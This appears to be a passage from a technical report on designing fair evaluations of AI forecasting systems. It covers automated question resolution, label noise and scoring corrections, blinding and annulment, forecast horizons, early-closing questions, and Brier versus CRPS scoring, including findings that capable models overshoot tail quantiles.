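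### Automating the questions and their resolution

Court cases, treaties and product launches don't fit a monthly template, and writing a separate rule for each takes time. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how FutureSearch used language-model agents with web access to do this work. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts. Other agents rated each question on quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. The ambiguity check covered definitions, time zones and the difference between "at least" and "more than". The researchers kept only questions with the top rating on all three criteria and removed duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the drafts.

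The questions concerned events up to the end of December 2025, and the system resolved them in January 2026. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. For the 131 questions on which they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The system recorded 436 "yes" outcomes and 1,058 "no" outcomes, and annulled 5 questions.

An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand. The system had got four wrong, reversing two yes-or-no outcomes and resolving two questions that it should have annulled. Three of the 100 needed annulling, one because of the shutdown. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulling (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the system gets 4.9% wrong (1.6% to 9.8%).

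If the 3.9% estimate is right, about 58 of the 1,499 questions needed annulling, and the system caught five. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because they tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the source was admissible. Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% favourably with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. But the interval around their estimate includes 8%, and their questions ran for only about three months, which leaves less time for a source to disappear. Outside experts also read 149 of the questions and rated 12 (8.1%) ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

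Checking a question by hand took 13 minutes on average. At that rate, checking the whole set would take about 325 hours and checking a sample of 100 would take about 22, so a benchmark that resolves its questions automatically can still estimate its error rate from a hand-checked sample.

### What wrong outcomes do to a good forecaster

Wrongly recorded outcomes, or label noise, do not affect all forecasters equally. Suppose the resolver records the wrong answer on a share η of questions, regardless of what the true answer is. As Paleka and colleagues set out, an event with true probability p then has this probability of going down as "yes":

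(1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

With η = 0.05 and p = 0.99, the result is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.941. A proper scoring rule rewards the best forecast of what the resolver records, so the best report is 94.1%, even though the true probability is 99%. The table gives the expected Brier scores for three forecasts of this event.

| Forecast | All outcomes correct | 5% of outcomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
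| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0579 |
| 0.941 | 0.0123 | 0.0555 |
| 0.90 | 0.0180 | 0.0572 |

A forecaster who correctly says 99% now scores worse than one who says 90%. The distortion is largest for confident forecasts. When the true probability is 70%, the best-scoring forecast drops only to 68%, and at 50% it doesn't change.

The effect is stronger under the logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome. Paleka and colleagues consider a case where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster who never goes below 9.1% or above 90.9% gets a better expected score than one who always reports the true probability.

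An error rate of 5% is plausible but on the high side. Paleka and colleagues cite 1% to 5% for an earlier automated resolver, and in FutureSearch's hand check 2 of the 100 outcomes were reversed. At a 2% error rate, the best forecast to report for an event with a true probability of 99% is 97.0%.

If the error rate is known, the evaluator can correct the score. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) gives a general method. When both kinds of error are equally common, it comes down to

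corrected score = [(1 − η) × score on the recorded outcome − η × score on the opposite outcome] / (1 − 2η)

For the forecast of 0.99, this gives 0.0099 on average, the same as with perfect records. But the evaluator needs a good estimate of η, and FutureSearch's interval of 1.6% to 9.8% (which also counts missed annulments) is too wide for a precise correction. The formula also assumes that errors are unrelated to the forecasts. Noise can make comparisons between question sets misleading even when the score remains proper. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that rankings may be wrong if the outcomes used to grade different forecasts contain different amounts of noise.

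### Annulment and blinding

Metaculus distinguishes two reasons for not scoring a question. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them. Both options are sometimes necessary, but they also let an evaluator remove questions after seeing who got them right.

Suppose systems A and B have the same average Brier score on 100 questions, ten of which have wording so arguable that annulling any one of them would be defensible. A scored 0.09 and B 0.49 on five of the ten, and the scores were reversed on the other five. If an evaluator annuls only the five that A lost, A's total falls by 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 relative to B's, which puts A ahead by an average of 0.021 on the remaining 95 questions.

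This can happen without bad intent. Developers complain about questions their system got wrong, and evaluators look harder at surprising results. Metaculus therefore requires stronger evidence for complaints about unclear criteria if nobody raised the problem while the question was open. Checking only the outcomes a favoured system missed has a similar effect, because errors in that system's favour stay in the data.

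Blinding the resolver removes most of this freedom. The resolver gets the question, the criteria and the sources, but no forecasts, system names or interim scores. They record the outcome or annulment, the reason for it and a link to the evidence. Someone else matches these decisions to the forecasts only after all the decisions are locked. Any later correction goes into a log, and the evaluator reports the result with and without it. FutureSearch's published resolver prompt follows part of this procedure: it includes the question and its criteria but no forecasts, and it requires the agent to list its links and search queries and note possible weaknesses in its reasoning. Blinding is harder for questions from prediction markets, because a resolver who searches for the answer may come across the market price.

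Hiding the forecasts from a language model that resolves the questions does not help if the same model made some of them. Gemini 3 Pro was FutureSearch's main resolver and also its best forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.134 against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If Gemini misread a question the same way in both roles, its forecast would be scored as correct. This probably does not explain its whole lead. Reversing an outcome changes the gap between two forecasters' scores on that question by twice the difference between their probabilities. If 2% of outcomes were reversed, the two models' forecasts on those questions would have to differ by an average of 0.375 in Gemini's favour to produce its 0.015 lead. A resolver from another developer would still be a better choice.

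A blind rule can also favour one side if it discards one kind of outcome more often. *CruxBench* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, instructs its resolver model to prefer precision over recall and to leave a question unresolved if the evidence is missing, indirect or conflicting. This should reduce errors in the recorded outcomes, but direct evidence that something didn't happen is often hard to find. If 30 of 100 events happen, and a strict resolver confirms all 30 but only 50 of the 70 that didn't happen, the base rate among scored questions rises from 30% to 37.5%. That helps any system that leans towards "yes". The models FutureSearch tested leaned that way, with average forecasts of 0.37 to 0.42 when only 29% of the events happened. A rule can avoid the problem by naming a register or publication and counting the event as "no" if it isn't listed there by a given date.

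No resolution rule covers every case. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would "regularly sell" cultured meat. Five years later, an arbiter had to decide what the words meant. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that question writers can either specify the details beforehand or state general principles and a procedure for deciding later. Questions that resolve on official statistics rarely need the second approach. In a comparison between systems, it is acceptable only if the people deciding later have not seen the forecasts.

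### Signs of loose resolution

Readers can often spot weak resolution rules in a published evaluation without seeing any forecasts. Wen and Gui complain in *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* that benchmarks often report overall scores without specifying what counts as the end state of a question. If a paper prints only question titles, readers can't tell whether "inflation" meant core or all-items inflation. A phrase like "according to credible reports" is fine for the death of a head of state but not for a statistic that several agencies publish differently.

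The numbers of questions annulled and scored should add up to the number asked, with a reason given for each annulment. FutureSearch and Metaculus annul roughly 4% to 8% of questions, so a set of a thousand varied news questions with no annulments probably contains some that the resolver should have annulled. A much higher rate may mean that the questions were poor or that some were removed selectively. Other bad signs are criteria edited after forecasting closed, an automated resolver with no hand-checked error rate, and a resolver who could see the forecasts. If a paper includes forecasts for the annulled questions, readers can score each of these questions first as "yes" and then as "no" to see whether the leading system could lose first place.

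## Fixing the forecast horizon and the closing date

Even with a perfect resolution rule, a question's difficulty depends on how far ahead the system must forecast. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within a year, spread evenly over the months, so that its chance of happening within one month is 2.5%. A forecaster who knows only these base rates has an expected Brier score of 0.025 × 0.975 ≈ 0.024 on the one-month question and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the twelve-month question. The one-month score looks almost nine times as good, although the forecaster is equally skilled on both questions.

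Recent news also affects scores. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's public data, compared the market price on the day forecasts were due with the price ten days earlier for 3,175 resolved market questions. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. That gap is nearly half of the 0.017 by which superforecasters beat the market price on the resolved market questions they answered, so an evaluator has to record a system's forecast and its baseline at the same time.

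Some forecasters are better at using background knowledge and others at reacting to news, so their ranking can change with the forecast horizon. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sports. Far ahead of the outcome, several leading models, which could see the market price, were more accurate than that price. Close to the outcome, the market was more accurate because traders took in breaking news faster.

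Yang and colleagues then excluded all forecasts from the last three hours because, they argued, these depend more on access to live information than on reasoning. On the remaining forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, both ±0.006. The reason for the exclusion is sensible, but they say they adopted it after seeing how accuracy changed with time, and it removes the period in which the market did best.

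Market prices may also be less accurate at long horizons for reasons unrelated to information. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models simulated traders and had the same information whether the market ran for four days or two years. Prices were less accurate in the two-year market, and paying traders interest on their positions removed about 83% of the accuracy gap. If real traders are equally reluctant to tie up money, a system can beat a two-year market price more easily than a four-day one.

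Horizon does not always matter this much. When Zhao and colleagues rescored their models on estimates from the day before each release, the top two swapped places, but the gap between them was only 0.010 and could easily be noise. In Islam and Mohammed's business panel, the rankings at six and twelve months correlated at 0.98, although errors were larger at twelve. The panel's methods used past figures but no news, which may be why the horizon made so little difference.

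### One horizon, several, or an average

The simplest rule is to name one primary horizon, such as 30 days, and report any others separately. The primary horizon should match the one people will use, though this is not always practical. Field Nation, for example, plans twelve months ahead, but Islam and Mohammed ran their main comparison at six months because the company's own system selects its methods using six-month results.

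To combine several horizons into one score, an evaluator has to fix the weight of each horizon. Suppose system A is better at seven days and system B is better at 180 days, and 90% of the forecasts resolved so far are seven-day ones.

| System | Brier score, 7 days | Brier score, 180 days | Equal weights | All resolved forecasts pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.170 | 0.114 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.165 | 0.137 |

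B wins if the horizons are weighted equally, and A wins if the evaluator pools all resolved forecasts. With pooling, the weights also change as more 180-day outcomes come in, so the winner can depend on the report's date.

The third option is to average the score over the whole life of a question. Metaculus' *New scoring system* (2016) introduced this to reward people for being right early and for as long as possible, "rather than just sneaking in with a prediction at the end". Each forecast counts for as long as it stands, so a last-minute forecast has very little effect, according to the announcement. Metaculus also has "spot" scores, which use only the forecast standing at one specified moment.

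The forecasting schedule also affects how much weight each period gets. Yang and colleagues place each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the close. Starting 64 days before the close, this produces forecasts at 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days. If an evaluator averaged the seven scores equally, the last eight days would get 4/7 of the weight, or 57%. If the evaluator instead weighted each forecast by how long it stood, the last eight days would get 8/64, or 12.5%.

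### The time-weighted Brier score

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, propose a score that gives more weight to later days. For a yes-or-no question that is open for T days,

time-weighted Brier score = Σ wₜ(pₜ − o)² / Σ wₜ

where pₜ is the forecast on day t, o is the outcome and the weight wₜ rises with t. In the linear version, which they recommend as the default, wₜ = t. A day without a forecast gets the score of an uninformed 50% forecast, which is 0.25 on the scale used so far.

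Suppose an event happens after ten days. One forecaster gives it a probability of 0.9 for the first five days and 0.3 for the last five, and another does the reverse. Both have an average Brier score of 0.25. If the weights rise linearly with each day, the first scores 0.36 and the second 0.14, where lower is better. Schuler and colleagues argue for penalising late mistakes more because forecasting gets easier as information accumulates, and someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at the start. Favouring the forecaster who was right later may still seem odd, since decisions often depend on early forecasts.

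Schuler and colleagues tested time-weighted scoring on 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions in a geopolitical tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Researchers had usually averaged each person's Brier score over only the days when that person had a forecast, which lets people improve their scores by waiting. The time-weighted scores led to noticeably different conclusions about who was good. Short probability training and working in teams had slightly improved the ordinary scores but had no detectable effect on the time-weighted ones. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team meetings delay people's forecasts by taking up time.

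Most of this difference seems to come from penalising missing days. A version that fills them in with 50% forecasts but weights all days equally gave statistically the same results as the linear version. An AI system that has to answer on a fixed timetable has no missing days, so its timetable will probably matter more than the choice between equal and linear weights.

The case for linear weights over equal ones is also fairly weak. In simulations, the linear score tracked true skill more consistently, but this advantage disappeared when skill was unrelated to how early and how often people forecast. On the real data, Schuler and colleagues prefer it because it gives superforecasters the largest lead. The superforecasters had earned that title through earlier accuracy, so their lead does little to test a new definition of skill.

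They recommend choosing the weights beforehand, since forecasters respond to them. With exponential weights (wₜ = eᵗ), which they also tested, the last day alone counts for about 63% of the score on a question open for more than a few days.

### Questions that close early

A question about whether something will happen by a given date can resolve "yes" early, but it can't resolve "no" until that date has passed. Suppose 30% of 1,000 questions of the form "Will X happen within 12 months?" resolve "yes", spread evenly over the year. After three months, about 75 have resolved, all of them "yes". One forecaster gives the correct 30% on every question and another gives 60%.

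| Forecast on every question | Month 3 (75 resolved) | Month 11 (275 resolved) | Month 12 (all 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The 60% forecaster, whose probability is twice the correct one, leads until the closing date. Having more resolved questions before then does not fix the ranking, and a significance test would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Comparing both forecasters with an accurate market doesn't help either. The market price would also be 30% and score 0.49, so the 60% forecaster would appear to beat it by 0.33.

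The bias lasts even longer in a benchmark that keeps adding questions. If an evaluator launches a batch like this every month and scores whatever has resolved, four batches will have closed by month 15, and the later ones will have contributed only "yes" outcomes. About 50% of the resolved questions will then be "yes", although the true rate is 30%. The 60% forecaster stays ahead until month 18.

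The bias reverses when a question asks whether something will last. One question in the tournament that Schuler and colleagues analysed was whether Bashar al-Assad would remain President of Syria through 31 January 2012. It could close early only if the answer was "no".

There are two remedies. One is to leave every question out of the score until its scheduled closing date has passed, even if the outcome has been known for months. The other is to fix the list of questions in advance, make sure that all of them close before a stated date, and report nothing until then. Both delay the results, which is a reason to write questions with shorter deadlines rather than to score long ones early.

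ForecastBench has used a third approach for market questions, grading forecasts on open questions against the crowd's current forecast. In the example, a well-informed crowd would put the remaining 925 questions at about 24% after three months. Including them this way gives the 30% forecaster a score of 0.04 and the 60% forecaster 0.13, which ranks them correctly. But Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can get a perfect interim score by copying the crowd's forecast.

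Backtests have the same problem if they include questions that resolved early, like the one about Queen Elizabeth living to 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for the same reason. If a system infers the answers from the early resolution and lowers its score on such questions from 0.25 to 0, its average improves by 0.0095 in the first dataset and 0.025 in the second. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which the evaluator could have verified every possible answer by the evaluation date.

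Averaging over a question's life needs a similar precaution. Suppose a two-month question has a 20% chance of resolving "yes" at the end of the first month and a 20% chance of doing so at the end of the second. The honest forecast in the first month is 40%. If the evaluator averages only over the months in which the question was open, the first forecast counts fully when the question closes early but only half when it stays open. The best first-month report is then

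(0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × ½) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that weights have to be equal or decided in advance for the score to remain proper. Metaculus therefore averages scores up to the scheduled closing date and enters zero for the time after an early resolution. With this rule, the best report in the example is again 40%. In the time-weighted Brier score, T also has to be the scheduled number of days, or the outcome will change the weights.

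### Several forecasts on one series

Suppose a system predicts that a share price will be higher in 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. The results of these four tests are correlated, because each longer period includes the shorter ones. If daily price changes are independent, the correlation between the changes over a short horizon h and a longer one H is √(h/H). For 90 and 180 days that is 0.71, and the two changes go in the same direction 75% of the time.

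The correlation between hits averages about 0.30 across the six pairs of horizons, so the four forecasts for each series provide as much evidence as 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.30) = 2.1 independent ones. If an evaluator tests 100 unrelated series at these four horizons, the 400 forecasts are equivalent to about 210 independent ones. A standard error that assumes all 400 are independent should be nearly 40% larger.

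Forecasts of the same length also overlap when they start on nearby dates. Two 30-day forecasts made a day apart share 29 of their 30 days. *QuantHarness* (2025), which presents a trading system built on language models, reports 80% directional accuracy in a case study of the S&P 500 index. That is eight correct calls out of ten, on overlapping windows that start five price bars apart within a single stretch of 100 bars. Someone flipping a coin would get at least eight of ten independent calls right 5.5% of the time. If the overlap reduced the ten windows to the equivalent of five independent calls, the coin-flipper would get at least four of the five right 19% of the time.

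Overlapping forecasts can make results look more precise than they are. An evaluator can avoid this by starting each forecast after the previous one has ended, or by treating all forecasts on one series as a single unit in the significance test. Islam and Mohammed's main comparison used six-month forecasts that started every three months, with up to eight for each customer. As a check, they repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen starting date per customer. The gap in average rank needed for two methods to count as different rose from 0.37 to 0.92, but the ranking hardly changed. Overlap had exaggerated the precision of the results without favouring particular methods.

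### The short horizons of ForecastBench

ForecastBench asks for forecasts up to ten years ahead, but a leaderboard can only use those whose dates have passed. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the resolved questions are skewed towards the shortest horizons and questions built from databases. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters, but the timetable supports its point. A system joins the preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, when only its seven-day forecasts can have resolved. When it joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, its score on database questions is based on seven-day and 30-day forecasts.

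Early rankings can change as more questions resolve. According to Good Judgment, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and only one still did in April. The Forecasting Research Institute says its own analysis found early results robust, and by July it counted 17 submissions above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. Both can be right, since a ranking may be stable overall while systems near a cutoff move above or below it.

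Market questions count for half of the overall score. Each takes one forecast of the final outcome, however far off that is, instead of forecasts at fixed horizons. Dominus reports that 57 of the 90 market questions the superforecasters answered in July 2024 had resolved by August 2026. The other 33 were still open, so the comparison leaves out the questions that take longest to resolve.

The parity the institute announced in July 2026 is therefore mainly evidence about short horizons. Dominus labels the leading Cassi AI entry with the date 10 May 2026. If that is when it first made forecasts, none of its 90-day forecasts had come due by the announcement on 16 July. The result supports using such a system to forecast next month's figures, but it is little evidence of how well it would forecast next year's. Citing research on financial markets, Paleka and colleagues warn that success at short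 horizons may not carry over to longer ones.

Evidence on long-range human forecasts is also scarce. Rethink Priorities found few resolved questions on Metaculus with horizons of more than five years, so it had to rely mostly on PredictionBook, an older site where users judge their own questions. The first three-year outcomes from the superforecasters' July 2024 round on ForecastBench are due in July 2027.

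## Fixing thresholds, or scoring the whole distribution

Many forecasts are about a number, such as next month's measles cases in a state, and the Brier score can grade them only at a chosen threshold. Suppose two systems forecast the case count, which turns out to be 120. The table gives the probability each system assigned to the count exceeding each of three thresholds.

| Threshold | Exceeded? | A's probability | B's probability | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
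|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 150 | No | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 200 | No | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

With an outcome of 120, A wins at a threshold of 100, and B wins at 150 and 200. A gives a higher probability of exceeding each threshold, so it does better at thresholds below the outcome and worse at those above it. An evaluator who already knows the outcome can therefore decide whether A or B wins by choosing which round number to use as the threshold.

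### Scoring every threshold at once

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids the choice by adding up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

In this formula, y is the outcome and F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z. The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. Using only the three thresholds in the table, which are 50 cases apart, gives a rough CRPS of 50 × 0.62 = 31 for A and 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 for B. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same unit as the outcome, which here is cases. If a system forecasts a single number with complete certainty, its CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

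Evaluators usually ask language models for a few quantiles instead of a full distribution. The 90th percentile, or p90, is the value that the system thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. Pinball loss grades one such quantile. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ (0.9 for the p90), it is

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below q

If the p90 is 200 and the outcome is 120, the pinball loss is 0.1 × 80 = 8. If the outcome is 280, the loss is 0.9 × 80 = 72. Because a forecast that is too low is penalized nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, a system minimizes its expected loss by reporting the value it thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1. With only five quantiles, an evaluator has to approximate it, either by averaging the five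 losses or by joining the quantiles with straight lines, and should choose the method before the outcomes are known.

A Brier score can't be worse than 1, but CRPS has no upper limit. Suppose cases have been doubling every week and now stand at 100. Two models both give an 80% chance that cases will be above 100 in two months, but one has a p90 of 1,000 and the other a p90 of 100,000. If the epidemic ends early and the outcome is 120, the two models have the same Brier score at a threshold of 100, but their pinball losses at the p90 are 88 and 9,988.

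### A ranking of models that reversed

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute found this pattern across 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. They measured the models' general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. They calculated the rank correlation between ability and forecasting accuracy. A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

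Their first test used FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations compete. Computer players played each game to a certain turn. The models then read a report on the state of the world and forecast quantities such as a civilisation's population, territory and treasury at seven later points. Some questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the Romans' treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. For matching questions, the models gave five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

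On the yes-or-no questions, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.45. On the quantile questions, scored by CRPS, it was +0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at the longest (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). The type of question does not explain the difference, because the scores also disagreed when Merrill and colleagues derived yes-or-no forecasts from the same quantiles, using the median outcome as the threshold. For the four quantities that often fall, the correlation was +0.50 by Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS.

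The reversal came from the upper tail. More capable models raised their high quantiles to follow the accelerating growth. For pinball loss at the p90, the correlation with capability fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while at the p10 it hardly changed.

To find out what triggers this, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health intervention, and showed the models the first 60 days as unlabelled numbers. The correlation was −0.62. In a control set, where the series grew linearly before a similar crash, it was +0.61, so a crash alone was not enough to produce the reversal. The researchers then tested real data, again without labels.

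| Data | How far ahead | Correlation of capability with accuracy (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Measles, 1,339 seasons in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles, same seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| COVID-19, 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices, 19 US cities, from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Influenza, recent US seasons | Pooled | +0.14 (not significant) |
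| Influenza, epidemics of 1919–1951 | Pooled | +0.22 (not significant, 7 models) |

Merrill and colleagues say that before testing either disease, they specified the trigger as faster-than-linear growth with a risk of reversal. They explain the influenza result by noting that even the most explosive epidemics overshot only about threefold. But their stated trigger has no minimum size, so it is unclear whether the effect should have been expected for influenza.

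They also sorted the six game quantities into four that often fall and two that rarely do, before looking at the correlation for each. At the longest horizon, all four that often fall had negative correlations and the other two had positive ones. The main text gives the chance of this split as 1 in 64, but an appendix explains that the true chance is higher because the questions concern the same worlds. Only the treasury's correlation was significant on its own. The correlation for all four quantities that often fall was −0.50, but without the treasury it was −0.26, which is not significant. Neither of these advance choices appears to have a dated public record.

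A further experiment compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Both greater size and post-training made long-range forecasts of the artificial epidemics worse, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how the evaluator averages the scores. For the smaller model, post-training raised the median CRPS by 19%, but it raised a trimmed mean 360-fold, even though a trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series. A few very bad forecasts can dominate an average of CRPS, so the averaging method is another rule to fix in advance.

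### How far the reversal holds

Choosing a different single threshold would not have revealed the problem. On the measles data at 16 weeks, Merrill and colleagues calculated Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outcomes. More capable models did better at every threshold, with correlations between +0.28 and +0.55, but worse by CRPS, with a correlation of −0.40. Since CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, the reversal must come mainly from thresholds above the 90th percentile, which few outcomes reached but some forecasts did. They recommend using either a score that covers the whole tail or Brier scores at several high thresholds. The second option would have worked here only with thresholds well above the 90th percentile.

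At 16 weeks, the models' p90 for measles was usually too low. Outcomes fell below it only 21% of the time on average, when they should have done so 90% of the time. More capable models came closer to the correct share, so it is too simple to say that their upper quantiles were too high. The paper attributes their losses to the "more common" cases where outcomes stayed low, which is hard to reconcile with the 21%. A better reading of the measles result is that very large overshoots in a minority of forecasts outweighed improvements in the rest.

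Giving the models context changed the results considerably. Naming the country and start date moved the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Adding one sentence saying that the measles series described a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08. The correlation for house prices also rose above zero, but the one for hyperinflation did not change. Four of the models could still recognise the hyperinflation crises, correctly identifying the inflation in 46 of 48 direct questions. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that currency reform might stabilise prices, then gave a median about seven million times the eventual outcome. In practice, forecasting systems are nearly always told what they are forecasting, so the results with labels are more relevant to them.

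*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, did not find the reversal in its own simulations. The researchers tested 24 models on three simulators (a city-building game, an epidemic model and FreeCiv). They continued each saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers to estimate the true probability of each event, which let them remove luck from the score. If the true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is (f − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term, the excess score, depends on the forecast. A forecast of 0.4 for an event with a true probability of 0.3 has an excess score of 0.01, however any single run turns out.

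Across all nine tasks, the combined score correlated with capability at 0.86. In FreeCiv, accuracy by CRPS rose with capability (+0.59, with the same sign at every horizon), while accuracy by Brier score on questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95% barely rose (+0.18). The earlier paper found almost the opposite in the same game. The new quantile questions did not include the treasury, which had contributed much of the earlier result, and most of the models were different. Lee and colleagues also divided CRPS by a fixed scale for each kind of question. Scaling alone probably doesn't explain the change, because the earlier correlation for the four volatile quantities was still −0.49 with scaled scores.

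The correlation between capability and accuracy also changed sign for epidemic forecasts, from −0.62 for the earlier unlabelled epidemics to +0.75 when the report described the disease model and gave its parameters. This evidence is limited, since it comes from four simulated epidemics and forecasts of at most 40 days, but it fits the earlier finding that context often helps capable models.

Lee and colleagues also returned to the 1,339 measles seasons and found that, at 20 weeks, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 82.3% of the time, instead of at most 25%. The same error appeared in FreeCiv, where the rate was 55.8% at the longest horizon. The reversal is therefore not a general law about capable models, but it shows that two proper scores can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders, and that a benchmark made up only of yes-or-no questions, such as ForecastBench, can miss very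 large errors in the tail.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the growth had ended. Anyone who always predicts a reversal will do well on such a set. The measles seasons are better evidence because the researchers did not select them by severity.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains the more general problem with selecting cases by their outcome. After a financial crash or a storm, people look for whoever predicted it and ignore that person's false alarms. Suppose a market crashes in 5 months out of 100. An alarmist gives a crash a probability of 0.9 every month, and a sober forecaster gives it 0.05. In the crash months alone, the alarmist has a Brier score of 0.01 and the sober forecaster 0.90. Over all 100 months, their scores are 0.77 and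 0.05.

The same thing happens when forecasters give full distributions. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and a larger unpredictable part. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part, while the "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The "extremist" also knew the predictable part but added 2.5 to every forecast.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, thresholds from 1.64 up |
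|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist has by far the worst score overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes, those above 1.64. These outcomes average about 2.06, and only a third of that was predictable, so the perfect forecaster's central estimate for them averaged about 0.69, which is 1.37 too low. The extremist's averaged 3.19, which is only 1.13 too high. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same bias. When people look only at extreme events, even a well-calibrated forecaster seems to have underestimated them. If outcomes are highly predictable, the perfect forecaster also scores best on the extreme cases.

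Multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome rewards forecasters for exaggerating the probability of heavily weighted outcomes. A forecaster who believes the outcome has density g(y) does best by reporting a density proportional to w(y) × g(y). For example, if only outcomes above 1.64 count, the best report puts no probability below 1.64, even when the forecaster expects 95% of outcomes to fall there.

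An evaluator can make this mistake by accident when averaging over series of different sizes. Dividing each CRPS by the outcome to put small and large states on one scale is the same as using the weight w(y) = 1/y, and it encourages forecasts that are too low. Dividing by a figure known before the forecast, such as the state's past average, avoids this.

Selecting questions by something other than the outcome is also safe. Lee and colleagues defined rare-event questions as those with a true probability of at most 5%, whether or not the event happened in a given run. Nobody knows the true probability outside a simulation, but an evaluator can instead use the market price or base rate on the day forecasts are due.

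### Giving some thresholds more weight

An evaluator may have good reason to care most about high values, for example when judging forecasts of hospital admissions or floods. Threshold-weighted CRPS allows this without rewarding exaggeration:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight now depends on the threshold z, not on the outcome y. Every case counts, including the ordinary ones, so a forecaster who keeps predicting disasters scores worse each time none occurs. The score is proper because the Brier score at each threshold is proper, and a sum of proper scores with fixed, non-negative weights is also proper.

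The last column of the table uses a weight of 1 for thresholds from 1.64 up and 0 below. The extremist comes last again, but the other two score almost the same, 0.018 and 0.019. With a weight that rises smoothly around 1.64, they score 0.053 and 0.062. Lerch and colleagues suggest smooth weights partly because an all-or-nothing weight gives the same score to forecasts that differ only below the cut-off.

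As with a single threshold, the evaluator has to choose the weights before the outcomes are known. In the measles example, A would win if all the weight were on thresholds below 120, and B would win if it were all on thresholds above 120.

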